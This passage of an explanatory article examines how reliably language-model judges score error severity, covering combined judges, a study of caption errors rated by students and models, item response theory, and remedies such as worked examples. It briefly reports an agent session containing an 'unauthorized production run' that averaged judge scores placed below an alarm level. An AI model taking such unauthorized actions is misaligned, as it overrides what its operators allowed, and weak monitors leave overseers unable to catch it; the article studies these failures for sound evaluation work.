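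Combining judges from different developers worked better than asking one judge several times. A judge's score can be treated as the true severity plus a constant bias and random noise. Asking the same judge again averages out the noise but not the bias, which a second judge with the opposite bias may offset. Models from the same developer are often biased in the same direction because they make similar mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76, and those of the most similar pair of Claude models had a correlation of 0.78.

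Averaging scores from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reduced the average error modestly, from 0.90 to 0.85 points, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. Apollo Research picked these combinations using the same sessions it tested them on, so the benefit on new sessions would probably be smaller.

The reference scores also came from language models. Several of them scored, reviewed and corrected each session, with the advantage of knowing which failure had been inserted. Apollo's staff checked 100 results by hand and agreed with 99. But the comparison still measures how well a judge agrees with other models, and the Claude models are "lenient" only relative to that reference. For the production run, the staff thought either a 7 or an 8 was justifiable.

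### Which errors count as worse

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used human ratings as the reference in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* They took correct Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed one character in each, so that a man became a woman or a boy, or a yellow shirt became a purple shirt or a yellow coat. Then 25 students and four models rated the quality of each faulty description from 0 to 100, with low scores indicating severe errors.

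Two of the models, GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao, could process the photographs. The table shows their average scores and the students' when the photograph was visible.

| Error | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Clothing color | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 35 |

The students and the models all rated gender errors as the worst. The students rated color errors nearly as bad, scoring them 20 points lower than age errors. GPT-4o rated color and age errors about equally bad, as did the two DeepSeek models, which saw only text. Doubao was the only model to rank color errors second, as the students did, but its scores for the four kinds of error spanned only 14 points, half the students' range.

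Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender from text but lack the human brain's special processing of color. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. The human order isn't fixed either. An earlier study by van Miltenburg and colleagues found that people judged color errors the most severe.

An overall correlation can easily hide such a difference. For the text-only version, DeepSeek-V3's scores had the highest correlation with the students' scores of the four models (0.78), even though it misjudged one of the four kinds of error. A company that chose it for that correlation might not expect it to treat a wrong color in a product description so lightly.

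The scores also depended on whether raters saw the photograph or, in the text-only version, a correct description of it. For age errors, GPT-4o's average score was 32 points higher in the text-only version, while the students' was 2 points lower. So a 50 from GPT-4o indicates a relatively mild error when it has seen the photograph and a relatively bad one when it has read the description.

### Telling a harsh judge from an inconsistent one

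When a judge's scores don't match the reference, the judge may be consistently too harsh, or it may be erratic. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two by estimating the judge's properties and each item's quality together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version with this formula:

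P(score of at least *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

On a severity scale, θ is how bad the item is and b_k is the judge's threshold for score *k*. A harsh judge has low thresholds. The parameter *a* measures how sharply the judge separates items on either side of a threshold, so an inconsistent judge has a low *a*. Sachdeva and Boudol's model of hateful comments had no such parameter, so it treated every rater as equally consistent.

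The table gives the chance that three invented judges call an error "serious" or worse.

| How bad the error is (θ) | Harsh (a = 4, b = 0) | Lenient (a = 4, b = 1) | Inconsistent (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 73% |

Lowering the lenient judge's threshold by 1 would make it identical to the harsh judge. Changing the threshold would not help with the inconsistent judge, which often labels trivial errors as serious and misses about a quarter of the worst ones.

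Choi and colleagues gave seven models the same scoring instructions in four wordings: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They let the thresholds and *a* differ between wordings but kept one quality θ for each item. They then ran two checks. To pass the first, items with the same score had to be about equally similar in quality under every wording, with up to 10% variation allowed. To pass the second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to be real rather than estimation error.

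No model passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini measured the fluency of summaries well under any one wording (89% of the variation in its estimates was real), but on the first check its results varied by 60% between wordings. A developer could largely avoid this problem by never changing the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored factual consistency, its results varied by only 7% between wordings, but just 55% of the variation in its estimates was real.

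Longer scales gave better measurements up to a point. Replacing a three-point scale for how natural a conversation sounded with a five-point one raised the real share from 57–87%, depending on the model, to 91–95%. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

This method estimates an item's quality from the judge's own scores, so it can't detect errors that the judge makes consistently. GPT-4o, for example, could pass both checks while treating every color error as mild. As with Ana's and Ben's labels, the method also can't show whether harsher scores come from detecting more harm or from applying lower thresholds.

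Choi and colleagues therefore also compared the models' quality estimates with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, every model's typical estimate rose with the human score, but some rose faster than others, so the models roughly matched people on the order of the summaries but not on how far apart they were. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates sometimes leveled off or fell as the human score rose, so even the order was sometimes wrong. On text tasks, the correlation for individual items was only about 0.2 to 0.5, so the order was much more reliable on average than for any two particular summaries.

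### What each remedy improves

Developers can describe the severity levels in more detail, add worked examples, combine several judges or correct the scores using human ratings. These remedies help with different tests of calibration, and there isn't good evidence that any one of them helps with all four tests.

| Remedy | Order | Spacing | Shared thresholds | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions | Little evidence | Little evidence | Not enough alone | Mixed results |
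| Worked examples | Some gain | Untested | Clear but partial gain | Can shift scores |
| Judges from several developers | Small gain | Untested | Small gain | Untested |
| Correction against human ratings | No gain from a simple correction | Possible | Large gain | Needs new ratings for each task |

The evidence that detailed descriptions help is uneven. Every response in BiGGen-Bench came with a description of all five levels, yet one judge still lost 24 points when the numbers were reversed. All 16 of Apollo's judges had a severity rubric and still disagreed about what deserved a 7. In Choi and colleagues' tests of how natural conversations sounded, more detailed instructions reduced GPT-4o's variation between wordings from 28% to 10%, and also asking it to reason step by step reduced the variation to 1%. With GPT-4o-mini, the same two changes raised the variation from 11% to 21% and then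 47%.

Worked examples improve thresholds more. When Zhang and colleagues showed 30 scored clock drawings, five for each level, to GPT-5, the share of perfect drawings it recognized as perfect rose from 22% to 52%. The examples helped least at the severe end, where the share of unrecognizable drawings that it scored 0 rose only from 35% to 41%.

A single example in a judge's instructions can also pull other scores toward its own. The study of rubric layouts began after one example of a 4, added to the instructions for judging a financial assistant, shifted the scores of unrelated answers. The study later found that an example answer with a score from 1 to 4 pulled several judges toward that score, whereas an example of a 5 improved the match with human scores without pulling scores toward 5. Someone who wants a judge to recognize "seriously harmful" answers should therefore probably show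 it examples of every level, not just one bad answer.

Combining judges cancels only the errors they don't share. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models treated color errors too lightly, so averaging their scores would not correct this, even though the models come from two developers. Averaging can also pull scores toward the middle. For the unauthorized production run, the scores from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro average 6, below both the reference score of 8 and an alarm level of 7.

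The evidence that correcting a judge's scores against human ratings helps is strongest for thresholds. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, correction sharply reduced false fails. If the spacing of the human scale is meaningful, correction can also improve the judge's spacing by replacing each score with the average human rating of the items that got it. But a correction that uses only the score can't separate two items with the same score. Sonnet 4.6 gave both the production run and the public token a 2, so the two sessions will stay tied whatever number replaces it.

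A correction can improve the order if it also takes the kind of error into account. For instance, when the photograph is visible, subtracting 15 points from GPT-4o's scores for color errors would bring them into line with the students' scores. In the text-only version, the same correction would leave GPT-4o's scores far too high, so a developer would need new human ratings for each setting.

Those human ratings have their own weakness, because most forms make people choose one label. Suppose ten people rate an answer, and five choose "mild" and five "severe". Each group may think the other is wrong, or all ten may find both labels reasonable and have picked one at random. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, but a judge that labels the answer "severe" contradicts half of the people in the first case and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that collecting more of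 these ratings can never distinguish the two cases unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

This can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks and found that a judge selected using forced choices could perform up to 30% worse than the best one available. For toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh with forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers counted every rating that people found reasonable. They recommend letting raters mark all the labels that could apply. Ana could then mark both "slightly off" and "seriously harmful" for the paracetamol answer, and the developer could decide whether an answer that fits both descriptions should go to the safety team.
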